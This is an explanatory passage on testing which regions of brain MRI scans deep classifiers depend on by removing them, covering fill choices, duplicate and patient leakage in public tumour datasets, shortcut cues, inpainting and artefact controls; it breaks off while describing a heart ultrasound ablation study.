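# Testing which regions of a brain MRI scan a deep classifier depends on by removing them

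## What a removal test asks, and the scans it is used on

Input ablation tests which parts of an image a trained classifier depends on. The experimenter removes a region by replacing its pixel values, runs the classifier again and measures how much its output changes. In a brain MRI scan, the region may be the skull, the tumour, everything except the tumour, or the brightest pixels. The classifier is usually a deep neural network that sorts scans by tumour type or distinguishes people with dementia from healthy people.

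Suppose a network labels one slice of a scan "glioma", a common kind of brain tumour. The experimenter paints over the tumour in plain grey and runs the network again, and the label is still "glioma". Real networks behave this way. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) tested 44 trained networks on slices that kept only the non-tumour part. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) across three tumour types was still about 0.80 to 0.93. It fell to between 0.36 and 0.48 when the tumour was kept and the rest blanked out. Guessing would give 0.33.

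Li and Oluwadare stop short of concluding that these networks do not depend on tumours at all. The networks had trained on whole slices, and a tumour on a blank field resembles nothing in the training data. This mismatch between test and training images, called a distribution shift, can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy whatever the removed region contained. A tumour also swells and displaces the tissue around it, so painting over the tumour may leave signs of it behind.

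### The operation and its measure

Let x be the image as the network receives it, after any rescaling. Let m be a mask of the same size, equal to 1 at every pixel to remove and 0 elsewhere, and let r be the fill, the pixel values that go into the hole. The ablated image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · r

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the fill replaces it. The fill might be black, an average grey or synthetic healthy tissue, and the choice can change the result considerably. The effect of the removal is the change in some score s:

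Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

If s is the probability the network gives to "glioma" and it drops from 0.97 to 0.71, Δ is 0.26 even though the label has not changed. An experimenter who recorded only labels would report no effect. If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of Δ over a test set is the drop in accuracy.

The interpretation of a removal test also depends on which classes the network can output. A network trained only on three tumour types has no "no tumour" class, so it still outputs one of the three after the tumour is removed. If nearly half of its training slices were gliomas, it may output "glioma" largely by default. An unchanged tumour label is more surprising when the network could have output "no tumour".

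### Origin in occlusion experiments

The method goes back to work on ordinary photographs. To test whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what its output depends on. In a picture of a car, for example, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

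The same paper contains an early comparison with a control region. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same facial part in five pictures of dogs, then covered random patches instead, and checked how consistently the network's internal features shifted across the pictures. In the fifth layer, the shifts were more consistent for eyes and noses than for random patches, but by the seventh layer the difference had nearly disappeared.

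*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups occlusion under "input modification" methods and records that Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels in 2014. The choice of fill has therefore been a concern for almost as long as the method has existed. The brain MRI version adds a tumour mask (a map of the pixels that an expert or a program labelled as tumour), which lets the experimenter remove the tumour specifically, whereas a sliding square takes no account of anatomy.

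In machine learning, "ablation" more often means removing parts of the network, whereas input ablation changes only the image. Zeiler and Fergus also ablated the network, deleting layers to measure what each contributed.

### Information, use and signs of disease

People who run removal tests tend to slide between three different questions.

- Does the region contain information about the label?
- Does this particular trained model use the region?
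- Does the model use it as a sign of disease?

A removal test checks whether a trained model uses a region. The experimenter alters the test images and leaves the model unchanged, so the result applies only to that set of trained weights. To find out whether the region contains information, one can train a new classifier on that region alone. That result is about the data and doesn't depend on any existing model.

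The two can come apart by a wide margin. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, blacked out the brain and kept only the background, then trained simple classifiers on features that three pretrained networks computed from what remained. These classifiers chose the right one of four classes 84 to 88% of the time. But when Asare took six networks fine-tuned on whole images and blacked out the background instead, they lost only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The background carries plenty of information about the label, and the fine-tuned networks can do almost entirely without it. (Even that is a little weaker than saying they never use it, since the brain may supply the same information a second time.)

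It is harder to settle whether a model uses a region as a sign of disease, because a model can depend on the right region for the wrong reason, or on something irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. It examines two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy, one a deep network and the other an older type of model. The older model recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse images carried. Cutting out the tag weakened that model's "horse" answer but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers name such models after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was actually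 reading his questioner's body language.

The more general term is shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For brain scans, it is convenient to use the word for any cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not the disease sign the model is meant to use.

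Brightness is the cue that causes the most trouble for a removal test. In *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2015) gave a conventional, non-deep classifier only a histogram of the brightness values inside the tumour outline, which discards shape, texture and position. The classifier still identified the tumour type correctly 71% of the time on patients absent from its training data. A deep network could therefore be fairly accurate by responding to how bright the pixels are, whatever tissue they show. This is called intensity-driven reliance. Painting over the tumour would reduce the accuracy of such a network, but it would also reduce the accuracy of a network that had learned what tumours look like, so a drop after tumour removal is consistent with both.

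However, dependence on tissue outside the tumour need not be a shortcut, because a radiologist would also use that tissue to identify the tumour's type. When Cheng and colleagues widened the outline by 8 pixels, about 4 millimetres, accuracy with the same histograms rose to 82%. They attribute the rise to the tendency of tumours of one type to grow in similar places, which makes the neighbouring tissue evidence of the type.

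### The tumours

Most public datasets for this task contain three types of tumour. Gliomas arise from glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, and typically involve the white matter. They range from slow-growing tumours to glioblastoma, which Coffee, Elshiekh and Budhu (2025), in *Imaging in Neuro-oncology*, describe as the most common primary malignant brain tumour in adults. Meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours overall, grow from the membranes around the brain and usually lie against the skull. Pituitary tumours grow in the pituitary gland at the base of the brain, close to the internal carotid arteries and the point where the optic nerves cross.

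These locations affect how a removal test should be interpreted. Removing the skull may cut into the edge of a meningioma or erase the boundary that helps to identify it. A slice at the level of the pituitary gland also looks different from one near the top of the head, whether or not a tumour is present, so the level of the slice may itself help a classifier predict the label.

### What is bright in an MRI scan

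An MRI scanner produces a volume, which is a stack of slices through the head. Slices may be axial (horizontal), coronal (parallel to the face) or sagittal (running from front to back). Modern protocols often record the volume as small cubes, so software can re-slice it in any direction. Older clinical scans are coarser. Those that Cheng and colleagues collected have slices 6 millimetres thick with a 1-millimetre gap between them, which is too sparse for a good three-dimensional model. This is one reason so many classifiers work on single slices.

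The scanner can weight the signal in different ways, called sequences, and each makes different tissue bright. The main sequences for tumours are T1, T2 and FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery), plus T1 repeated after injecting a gadolinium-based contrast agent. The table covers scans without contrast and follows Case Western Reserve University's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) of the Brain and Spine*.

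| Tissue | T1 | T2 | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebrospinal fluid | dark | bright | dark |
| White matter | light | dark grey | dark grey |
| Cortex | grey | light grey | light grey |
| Fat in bone marrow | bright | light | light |
| Inflammation | dark | bright | bright |

Coffee and colleagues show a glioblastoma that is partly dark on plain T1 and brightens unevenly after contrast, because the agent collects where the tumour has damaged the blood-brain barrier. On T2 the swelling around the tumour is bright, but so is the normal fluid in the brain's cavities, and the dead, cystic parts of the tumour look much like that fluid. FLAIR suppresses the fluid and leaves the swelling bright. Removing "the bright region" would therefore remove different tissue in each sequence, and on T2 it would include a good deal of healthy anatomy.

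Healthy tissue can also look bright on contrast-enhanced T1, the sequence behind the most used slice dataset. Fat is bright even before the contrast agent, gadolinium, is injected. *Central Vein Sign and Paramagnetic Rim Lesions*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, lists the dura (the tough outer membrane of the brain), the choroid plexus and blood vessels among the structures that visibly brighten with gadolinium. The normal pituitary gland brightens too, because it has no blood-brain barrier. *Neuroimaging of pediatric tumors of the sellar region* shows an example in a healthy six-year-old. A classifier that responds to a bright spot at the base of the brain may therefore be responding to a tumour or to a healthy gland.

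Brightness in conventional MRI has no fixed units. A pixel value in computed tomography corresponds to a property of the tissue, but in conventional MRI it also depends on the hardware settings. Values can therefore differ even between scans from the same machine, according to *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer*. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer*, add that values vary within and between patients and between manufacturers, and that no standard correction exists.

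Researchers therefore rescale each image before training, but their methods differ. Li and Oluwadare stretched every slice between its own darkest and brightest pixels, while Cheng and colleagues used the 1st and 99th percentiles, so a cut-off of "0.8 and above" selects different tissue under the two schemes. If someone deletes the brightest pixels before stretching the slice to its new maximum, everything left gets brighter, and the test changes far more than the masked pixels. This is why x in the formula stands for the image after rescaling.

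### The public datasets

The collection known as Cheng or Figshare contains 3,064 contrast-enhanced T1 slices from 233 patients at two Chinese hospitals: 1,426 with glioma, 930 with pituitary tumours and 708 with meningioma. It has no tumour-free slices. Cheng (2015) released it as *brain tumor dataset* on Figshare, a research data repository. Three radiologists drew the tumour borders by hand, so every slice has a tumour mask, and the files include patient identifiers.

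The most popular four-class collection, on the data-sharing site Kaggle, merges Figshare with two other sets, SARTAJ and Br35H, and adds a "no tumour" class. Asare counted 7,216 images in the current release; earlier papers describe 7,023. The collection mixes viewing planes and sequences, so the same tissue can be bright in one image and dark in another. Asare matched 1,620 of the 1,816 tumour-free images to Br35H and none to Figshare, so a classifier might use an image's source as a shortcut. Another 2,489 images, all with tumours, matched none of the three original sets. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, cite a note by the Kaggle collection's curator that SARTAJ's gliomas were wrongly categorised.

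Masks are the scarcest resource for removal tests on the Kaggle collection. Asare could transfer an aligned expert mask from Figshare to only 165 of the 1,600 test images, and only 6 of those images had no near-copy in the training folder and no known patient in common with it.

BraTS, the dataset of the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, consists mainly of glioma volumes in all four sequences, with masks that divide each tumour into parts. Its organisers distribute the scans with the skull and scalp already removed, a step called skull-stripping, so researchers cannot use them as supplied to test whether a classifier depends on the skull. The same is true of two other public glioma collections that Duenweg and colleagues used, UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM.

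ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, is a North American study that has followed older volunteers since 2004, some healthy, some with mild memory problems and some with Alzheimer's disease. Its original T1 volumes still include the skull. The disease appears in them as gradual shrinkage of brain tissue, not as a tumour that could be painted over. Removal tests on ADNI mostly remove either the surroundings of the brain or whole anatomical structures such as the hippocampus.

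## Preparing the test images: patients, copies and image sources

A classifier may stay accurate after the tumour is removed from the test images because of the images it trained on. If these included another slice from the same patient, the rest of the head may be enough to predict the label. If the tumour-free images came from a different collection, the classifier may also predict the label from features specific to each collection. The experimenter has to check for both problems before removing anything.

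An experiment with meaningless labels shows how strong the first effect can be. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took eight slices from each of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and randomly labelled each person "patient" or "healthy". The scans carried no information about these labels, so a sound test should give about 50% accuracy. Three networks scored 94 to 96% when slices from the same person could fall in both the training and test sets, but 49 to 53% when each person's slices were kept in the same set.

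These slices had no skull, so the identifying features were in the brain itself, and removing the skull from a test image doesn't hide the patient's identity. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, also matched skull-stripped T1 scans of the same person across datasets, using standard preprocessing and direct image comparison without any training.

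### Copies

The search for copies has to be thorough. The curator of the Kaggle collection described its second release, from February 2026, as free of duplicates. But Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited that release before using it to compare quantum and conventional classifiers in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, and found that 79% of the official test images had a copy in the training folder.

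The search starts with exact copies. A checksum such as MD5 gives identical images the same short code, but it should cover the decoded pixels rather than the file, because the same picture saved twice can give two different files. Vangala and colleagues compared files byte by byte and found no match between the official training and test folders, whereas Duong and colleagues compared greyscale pixels and found 114 test images identical to a training image.

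Resized or recompressed copies need a perceptual hash, which encodes the coarse pattern of light and dark so that similar pictures get similar codes. On its own it is unreliable for medical scans, which all look much alike. One common hash setting flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where Vangala and colleagues could find no duplicates at all. When Asare grouped images by hash alone, false matches chained 1,500 training images into a single group. The hash should only propose candidate pairs, which the experimenter then compares pixel by pixel with the normalised cross-correlation:

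ρ(a, b) = (1/d) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (σₐσ_b)

Here a and b are the two images shrunk to thumbnails of d pixels, ā and b̄ are their mean brightness, and σₐ and σ_b are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 for two thumbnails that differ only in overall brightness and contrast. Duong and colleagues accepted a pair if the 64-bit hashes differed by at most 8 bits and the correlation was at least 0.95.

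Finally, the comparison has to cover mirrored and rotated copies. Duong and colleagues' original search, which left these out, found copies of 757 of the 1,600 test images. Repeating the search over the eight rotations and reflections of a square raised the count to 1,269. In the collection, 1,755 Figshare slices appear two to five times each, typically once as a mirrored greyscale image and once unmirrored in colour format. Many training programs flip images at random, so a mirrored copy is probably about as useful to the network as an unmirrored one.

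| Audit of the Kaggle test folder | Orientations compared | Test images with a copy in training | Test images traced to Figshare | Of those, patient also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | 1 | 460 (29%) | 201 | 192 |
| Asare | 1 | 569 (36%) | 305 | 296 |
| Duong and colleagues | 8 | 1,269 (79%) | 917 | 915 |

Based on the wider search, most of the tumour images that Asare could not trace to any source are probably mirrored Figshare slices. This helps with removal tests because each traced image can use the expert tumour mask from its original slice, which must be flipped or rotated to match.

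Checking some pairs by eye is worthwhile whatever the thresholds. Duong and colleagues inspected 130 accepted pairs, and all of them showed either the same image or two slices from the same examination. Most of the 40 rejected pairs they inspected did too, so even 79% is probably an undercount.

Test sets described as external also need to be searched for duplicates. Asare screened BDNeuro-MRI, a collection described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 72% of its images were near-duplicates of Kaggle images. Vangala and colleagues found 83% of SARTAJ inside the Kaggle collection, which is expected because SARTAJ is one of its declared sources. By contrast, Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates within the original Figshare release.

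### Patients

A search for copies may correctly keep two slices taken a few millimetres apart, because they are different images. However, they still show the same head and tumour, scanned with the same settings. The Figshare dataset has about 13 slices per patient, so splitting the slices at random puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets.

The Kaggle collection has no patient identifiers, but an experimenter can recover many of them by matching its images to the Figshare originals. Vangala and colleagues warn that some software swaps the rows and columns when it reads the Figshare files. Unless the experimenter transposes those images, nothing matches, and the two collections appear to have no images in common.

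Li and Oluwadare measured how accuracy on the Figshare slices changes when the same patients have images in both the training and test sets. They trained each of four networks twice, once with a patient-disjoint split, which prevents this overlap, and once with slices divided individually. The folds had the same size and the same number of each tumour type both times. Balanced accuracy was higher with overlap for every network, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points (from 0.939 to 0.982 for ResNet50). The gap persisted when they retrained two of the networks with new splits and new random seeds.

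The two divisions also differ in which slices the network trains on, so Li and Oluwadare ran a more controlled experiment that kept the test slices fixed and changed only part of the training set. One version included other slices from the test patients ("siblings"), and the control version replaced these with the same number of slices, of the same tumour types, from other patients. When every eligible test patient had siblings in the training set, the siblings raised ResNet50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in the other, and DenseNet121's by 4.5 and 1.9 points.

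Only the first of these results survived correction for multiple testing. All 16 exploratory estimates for the exposed patients were positive, but they overlap heavily, so they are not independent confirmations. The benefit also did not grow consistently as more patients were exposed. Siblings probably help, by an amount that varies a lot between folds. The experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a person from the effect of a shared scanner or tumour position.

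A patient-disjoint split can be built by linking any two images that are copies of each other or come from the same patient, then assigning each connected group of images to a single set. Duong and colleagues obtained 754 groups this way, the largest with 84 images. Unusually large groups are worth checking, since one false match can join unrelated patients. Images used to tune the model need to be separated from the training and test images in the same way.

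The Kaggle images from SARTAJ and Br35H have no patient identifiers, so slices from one examination may still end up in different subsets. Some Figshare identifiers differ only in their final letters, and nobody has explained what those letters mean. If they do not distinguish people, the dataset has 209 patients rather than 233, and the folds distributed with it separate some patients' images. It is therefore safer to merge identifiers that differ only in these letters.

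### Why deleting the affected test images is not enough

Three groups kept the existing classifier and dropped the contaminated test images from the Kaggle collection, but their results differed. Asare's six networks fell from 94.5–95.6% accuracy to 90.3–91.7% on the 773 images he counted as clean. Vangala and colleagues removed 460 copies, and balanced accuracy rose by only 0.009 on average. Duong and colleagues used the strictest definition of a clean image, which left 87 images, and their fine-tuned networks classified only 30 to 37% of them correctly.

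The disagreement arises largely because deletion changes the mix of images. Of those 87 images, 74 are gliomas from SARTAJ, which supplied none of the training gliomas and has doubtful labels. None of the 87 is tumour-free. A similar change in the mix probably explains much of Asare's drop. His most accurate network made 71 errors on the full test set, mostly on gliomas. The percentages imply that 67 of those errors were in the clean part, so deleting the other images removed hundreds of correct answers but only four errors.

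The cleaned set used by Vangala and colleagues must still contain many mirrored copies and known patients, although they take their result as evidence against memorisation of individual images.

Retraining gives a fairer comparison because the test images stay the same. Duong and colleagues trained identical models under two groupings. The first kept only the originally detected copies together, and the second also kept mirrored copies and all images from the same patient together. The stricter grouping lowered the scores of their fine-tuned pretrained networks by 3.3 to 3.6 points. The drop occurred in test images that, under the looser grouping, had a copy or another image of the same patient in the training data. The remaining images showed no clear change. Duong and colleagues withdrew their earlier estimate of under half a point, which came from comparing contaminated with clean test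 images.

A classifier trained on the official Kaggle split therefore has almost no suitable test images in that collection. The experimenter has to split the data again and retrain, or find scans of new patients.

### Image sources, file formats and sizes

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, image source can still correlate with class. Tabulating source against class, separately for each set, reveals this problem. In the Kaggle collection, such a table shows that almost all tumour-free images come from Br35H.

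File properties provide a quick way to measure the problem. Duong and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only image size, aspect ratio and colour mode (whether the file is stored as greyscale or colour). It distinguished tumour images from tumour-free ones with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "tumour". The main reason is that most tumour images are 512 × 512 pixels, while 99% of the tumour-free images are not.

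Vangala and colleagues added file size and compression settings and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for their fine-tuned ResNet-50, which used the images themselves. On the official test split of the chest X-ray collection, the same file properties gave only chance performance, so not every test set has this problem.

Resizing images to a common size leaves traces in the pixels, such as blur from interpolation, stretched proportions and different framing. A classifier could use these traces to infer an image's source, even though it never receives the file header or the original dimensions. These results measure how closely source and label are linked, but not how much a given network uses that link.

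Standardising the images helps only partly. Duong and colleagues blanked the background, cropped to the head, padded each image to a square and rescaled its brightness. A classifier given only an 8 × 8 thumbnail still picked the correct class out of four 69.7% of the time, down from 78.1%, because the viewing plane and coarse anatomy remain.

It is safer to work within one source, for example on the three tumour types in Figshare. This leaves out the "no tumour" class, and images from Figshare's two hospitals may still differ in ways nobody can check, since they carry no site labels. Some newer collections can't be checked by source. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* notes that the release of BRISC2025 it used, a collection of 6,000 images from several public sources, does not record each image's source.

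### How each fault distorts a removal test

Copies and shared patients usually make the tumour look less important than it would be for a new patient. With the tumour painted over, the rest of the slice still resembles a training image with the right label, so accuracy falls less than it would for a new patient. This error can exceed the 3 to 5 points measured on whole images, because networks that already score about 93% on new patients have little room to improve, but have much more when the tumour is removed. Li and Oluwadare found that some of the benefit from sibling images persisted when only non-tumour tissue was visible. The tumour can also look too important if painting over it spoils a match with a memorised slice.

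If the experimenter retrains a classifier on ablated images, the same faults make almost any remaining region look informative, because ablated test slices resemble ablated training slices. In the random-label experiment, which is the extreme case, the classifier reached about 95% accuracy on images that held no information about the label.

A correlation between image source and class also reduces the effect of removing the tumour, especially when the classifier only has to decide whether a tumour is present. Traces of the source remain outside the removed region, and the classifier can still use them to answer "tumour". Removing the skull and background distorts the result in the opposite direction. It may also remove borders, framing and other traces of the source, so accuracy falls more than the loss of anatomy would explain.

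Cleaning a test set by deleting images creates a different problem. If the network classifies only a third of the remaining images correctly, its accuracy is already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so removing any region of the scan can hardly lower it further.

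## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels, and whether to retrain

A standard classifier cannot take an image with missing pixels, so "removing" a tumour always means replacing its pixels with others. The measured change therefore combines the loss of the tumour with the effect of the replacement. A network trained on intact scans has also had no training on images with filled holes. Retraining it on such images would address this, but would produce a different network from the one under test.

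### What each fill destroys, leaves and adds

| Fill | Destroys | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | Brightness and texture | Outline of the hole | A black hole with a sharp edge |
| Mean of the image | Brightness and texture | Outline | A flat patch, often darker than brain tissue |
| Median of the remaining head | Brightness and texture | Outline | A flat patch at ordinary tissue brightness |
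| Random noise | Brightness and texture | Outline | Speckle unlike any tissue |
| Sampled tissue | Structure and the tumour's own brightness | Outline, more faintly | Grain |
| Blurring | Fine texture and sharp borders | Rough brightness, size and position | A smooth smudge |
| Interpolation from the edge | Everything inside the hole | Brightness at the border | A smooth patch without texture |
| Synthetic healthy tissue | The tumour's appearance | Displaced tissue outside the hole | Invented anatomy, blur or a seam |

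Filling the removed region with black is the simplest option and often the worst. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, a study of heart ultrasound, Han and Kim (2026) rejected black because a black patch in the middle of a scan is itself a signal. On a T1 brain scan, black is also ambiguous because cerebrospinal fluid and the background are both dark, so a network may respond to a black patch as it would to a fluid-filled cyst.

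Two papers that both report a "zero fill" may have shown their networks quite different images. Many networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and take images with the average ImageNet colour subtracted. A pixel set to zero before that subtraction is black, but one set to zero after it is a mid-grey at about 45% of full brightness.

Filling with the mean of the image causes a similar problem, because the mean includes the background. In the images that Duong and colleagues used, the head covers a median of 56% of the picture. If the rest is black, the mean of the whole image is only about 56% of the head's own mean, and the patch looks dark against the brain. Duong and colleagues used the median of the remaining head, which a few very bright pixels of fat or blood vessel barely affect. They also widened each tumour mask by 8 pixels before filling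 it, which helps to stop a bright rim from surviving. But widening also removes tissue just outside the tumour, which Cheng and colleagues found, using widened outlines, helps to identify the tumour's type. It is therefore worth running the test with and without the extra margin.

Sampled tissue, made of pixels drawn at random from healthy parts of the same head, blends in better than a flat patch. It has a normal mix of light and dark, but it has no structure and looks grainy because neighbouring pixels no longer match. Because the draw is random, the experimenter should repeat it several times and average the network's scores. Pure noise is just as grainy and may also contain brightness values found nowhere in the head.

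Blurring is a poor choice when brightness is the suspected cue. A bright tumour is still a bright patch after blurring, and a network that responds to bright spots may still respond to it. A small change in the network's output is therefore weak evidence that the tumour is unimportant.

### Synthetic healthy tissue

The most ambitious fill is a computer-generated image of what the tissue might have looked like without the tumour. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (Kofler, Steinbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition for programs that generate such images, a task known as inpainting. The organisers set the tumour region to zero, and the program fills it in using the rest of the scan.

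Nobody has a scan of the same patient without the tumour, so there is nothing to compare the filled-in tumour region with. The organisers therefore cut a second hole in healthy tissue and score the programs only there. They rank the programs on three equally weighted measures, including structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for a perfect match. The 2023 winner reached a median SSIM of 0.91, but its patches were blurry. The runner-up generated one horizontal slice at a time. Its slices looked convincing from that direction but showed stripes when viewed from the side or the front, which would matter for a classifier that works on all three planes.

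Scores have risen since. Zhang, Weng and Chen (2025), in *Robust 3D Brain MRI Inpainting with Random Masking Augmentation*, won the 2025 round with a mean SSIM of 0.919 on the test set. On the validation set they scored 0.873, against 0.841 for the 2024 winner and 0.812 for the 2023 winner. Their patches are still somewhat blurry, mostly in dark areas, which they attribute to a training objective that favors predicting an average of all plausible answers.

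Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, can produce sharper texture, but they are slow. Albertsen, Bjoernstrup and colleagues (2026) entered one, *CATCH*, in the 2026 round and reached a mean SSIM of 0.772 on 219 validation cases, which they do not consider directly comparable with earlier scores. They generated five versions of each patch and averaged them. One version took 5.8 minutes on a high-end processor and five took 29, so 200 patients would take about four days. Averaging the images improves the similarity score but probably smooths away texture. For a removal test, it may be better to run the classifier on each version separately and average its outputs.

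Albertsen and colleagues show some poorer reconstructions, including one whose brightness and boundary do not match the surroundings. They warn that a plausible patch may contain incorrect anatomy, and that a good score in healthy tissue does not establish accuracy where the tumour was. The second warning applies to the whole competition. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) comes closer to what a removal test needs. It describes one check of whether a standard anatomy-labelling program gives the same result on the generated image as on the true healthy one, and another of whether real stroke lesions have disappeared.

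An experimenter would also have to train a new program for the Figshare slices, which are thick, contrast-enhanced and include the skull. The BraTS programs learn from three-dimensional, skull-stripped T1 scans without contrast. Researchers in other fields do train their own programs. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), for example, describes a diffusion model that is trained only on normal mammograms and then fills the boxes that mark lesions, to create extra training images for a classifier. Figshare has no tumour-free slices, so a program for it would have to learn from the healthy parts of patients' brains, as the BraTS programs do.

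Even a perfect patch of healthy tissue would not move back the tissue that the tumour had displaced, so the brain in the image would still be distorted.

### How the outline of a hole can reveal the label

A network retrained on images with pixels removed can learn from the shape and position of the removed areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If someone blacks out the object in every picture and trains a new network on the results, that network can still score perfectly, because the black patch is where the object was. The paper also measures the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the black-and-white masks of removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy,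 compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Those masks came from heatmaps of a trained network, so they followed the objects closely. Tumour masks also leak information about tumour type, because different types grow in different places and shapes. Duong and colleagues predicted the type correctly from the mask alone 61.4% of the time, compared with 36.0% for always choosing the most common type.

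Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the rest with an identity from information theory. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the ablated image. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how well any retrained classifier can do. On the right, I(C; x′ | M), the quantity of interest, is what the ablated image reveals about the label to someone who already knows the mask. I(C; M) is what the mask reveals on its own, and the last term, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would add for someone who already has the ablated image. If the fill is a colour that occurs nowhere else, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and all of I(C; M) counts towards the result. A fill that hides the mask's outline makes the last term larger, which can cancel I(C;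 M).

Rong and colleagues also trained a small network to pick out the filled pixels. With a single fill colour, it made almost no mistakes. The same check takes little compute on brain scans. If the small network detects the filled pixels easily, a classifier probably can too.

Their remedy is to replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

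When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, the program solves all the equations together, then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averaging. This works well for pixels scattered across a photograph, but inside a large, compact tumour mask it would produce a smooth patch with no anatomy, which is probably easy to spot. Another option for brain scans is to cut decoy holes in each image, using tumour shapes from other patients, so that the real hole is harder to tell from the decoys.

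The leak is most serious when someone retrains the classifier, because the new network can learn which outlines go with which label. An existing network has had no chance to learn this, but it may still respond to a grey patch at the base of the brain if the patch resembles a pituitary tumour.

### Controls for the effect of the hole

An artefact control applies the same removal to a region that should not matter. If a hole in healthy tissue changes the output as much as a hole over the tumour, most of the measured effect comes from making a hole rather than from removing the tumour.

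The control can be a region of equal area elsewhere, a region chosen at random, or a copy of the tumour-shaped hole moved to another place. Li and Oluwadare included a shifted hole when they tested their 44 networks. Matching the shape as well as the area is safer. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset, either as random single pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained a network each time. Accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry nearly the same information, while removing a block can take away a whole bird. A network that has not been retrained could react in the opposite way, because scattered holes create many more edges than a single block.

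Kofler and colleagues' method for cutting holes in healthy tissue can be adapted to place a control region. Their program picks two random points in the brain outside the tumour and keeps the one farther from the tumour. It places a randomly mirrored and rotated tumour shape there, and tries again if the shape comes within 5 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of the tumour or if more than a quarter of it falls outside the brain. A control should have the size and shape of the patient's own tumour, so the competition's practice of pairing large tumours with small holes and small tumours with large ones would need to change. If the tumour is very large, there may be no room for a matching control.

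Healthy-looking tissue also needs checking. An expert who reviewed the competition's candidate regions found no suitable one in 2 of 570 glioma examinations and 7 of 284 meningioma examinations, because other disease was present.

The position of the control hole also matters. For a tumour on one side of the head, reflecting the hole across the midline puts it over the matching healthy anatomy. This is impossible for pituitary tumours, which sit on the midline. The control also assumes that the classifier doesn't depend on the region it covers. If that region contains a shortcut, the output will change a lot and the tumour will look less important than it is. Using several control positions per image makes this easier to notice.

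### Subtracting the control: a study of heart ultrasound

Han and Kim carried out the most complete version of this design, with sampled tissue, a control and a check on repeatability. Their method also applies to brain MRI classifiers, but their numbers don't, because they come from ultrasound videos of the heart.

The networks estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. One is a convolutional network called R(2+1)D and the other a transformer called VideoMAE. Han and Kim divided each video frame into a 7 × 7 grid and marked every cell that overlapped an expert's tracing of the ventricle by more than 20%. They filled the marked cells with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, leaving out the nearly black ones. For the control, they did the same to an equal number of cells elsewhere. The effect for each video is

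u = |change after ablation| − |change after control|

where both changes are relative to the estimate for the intact video.

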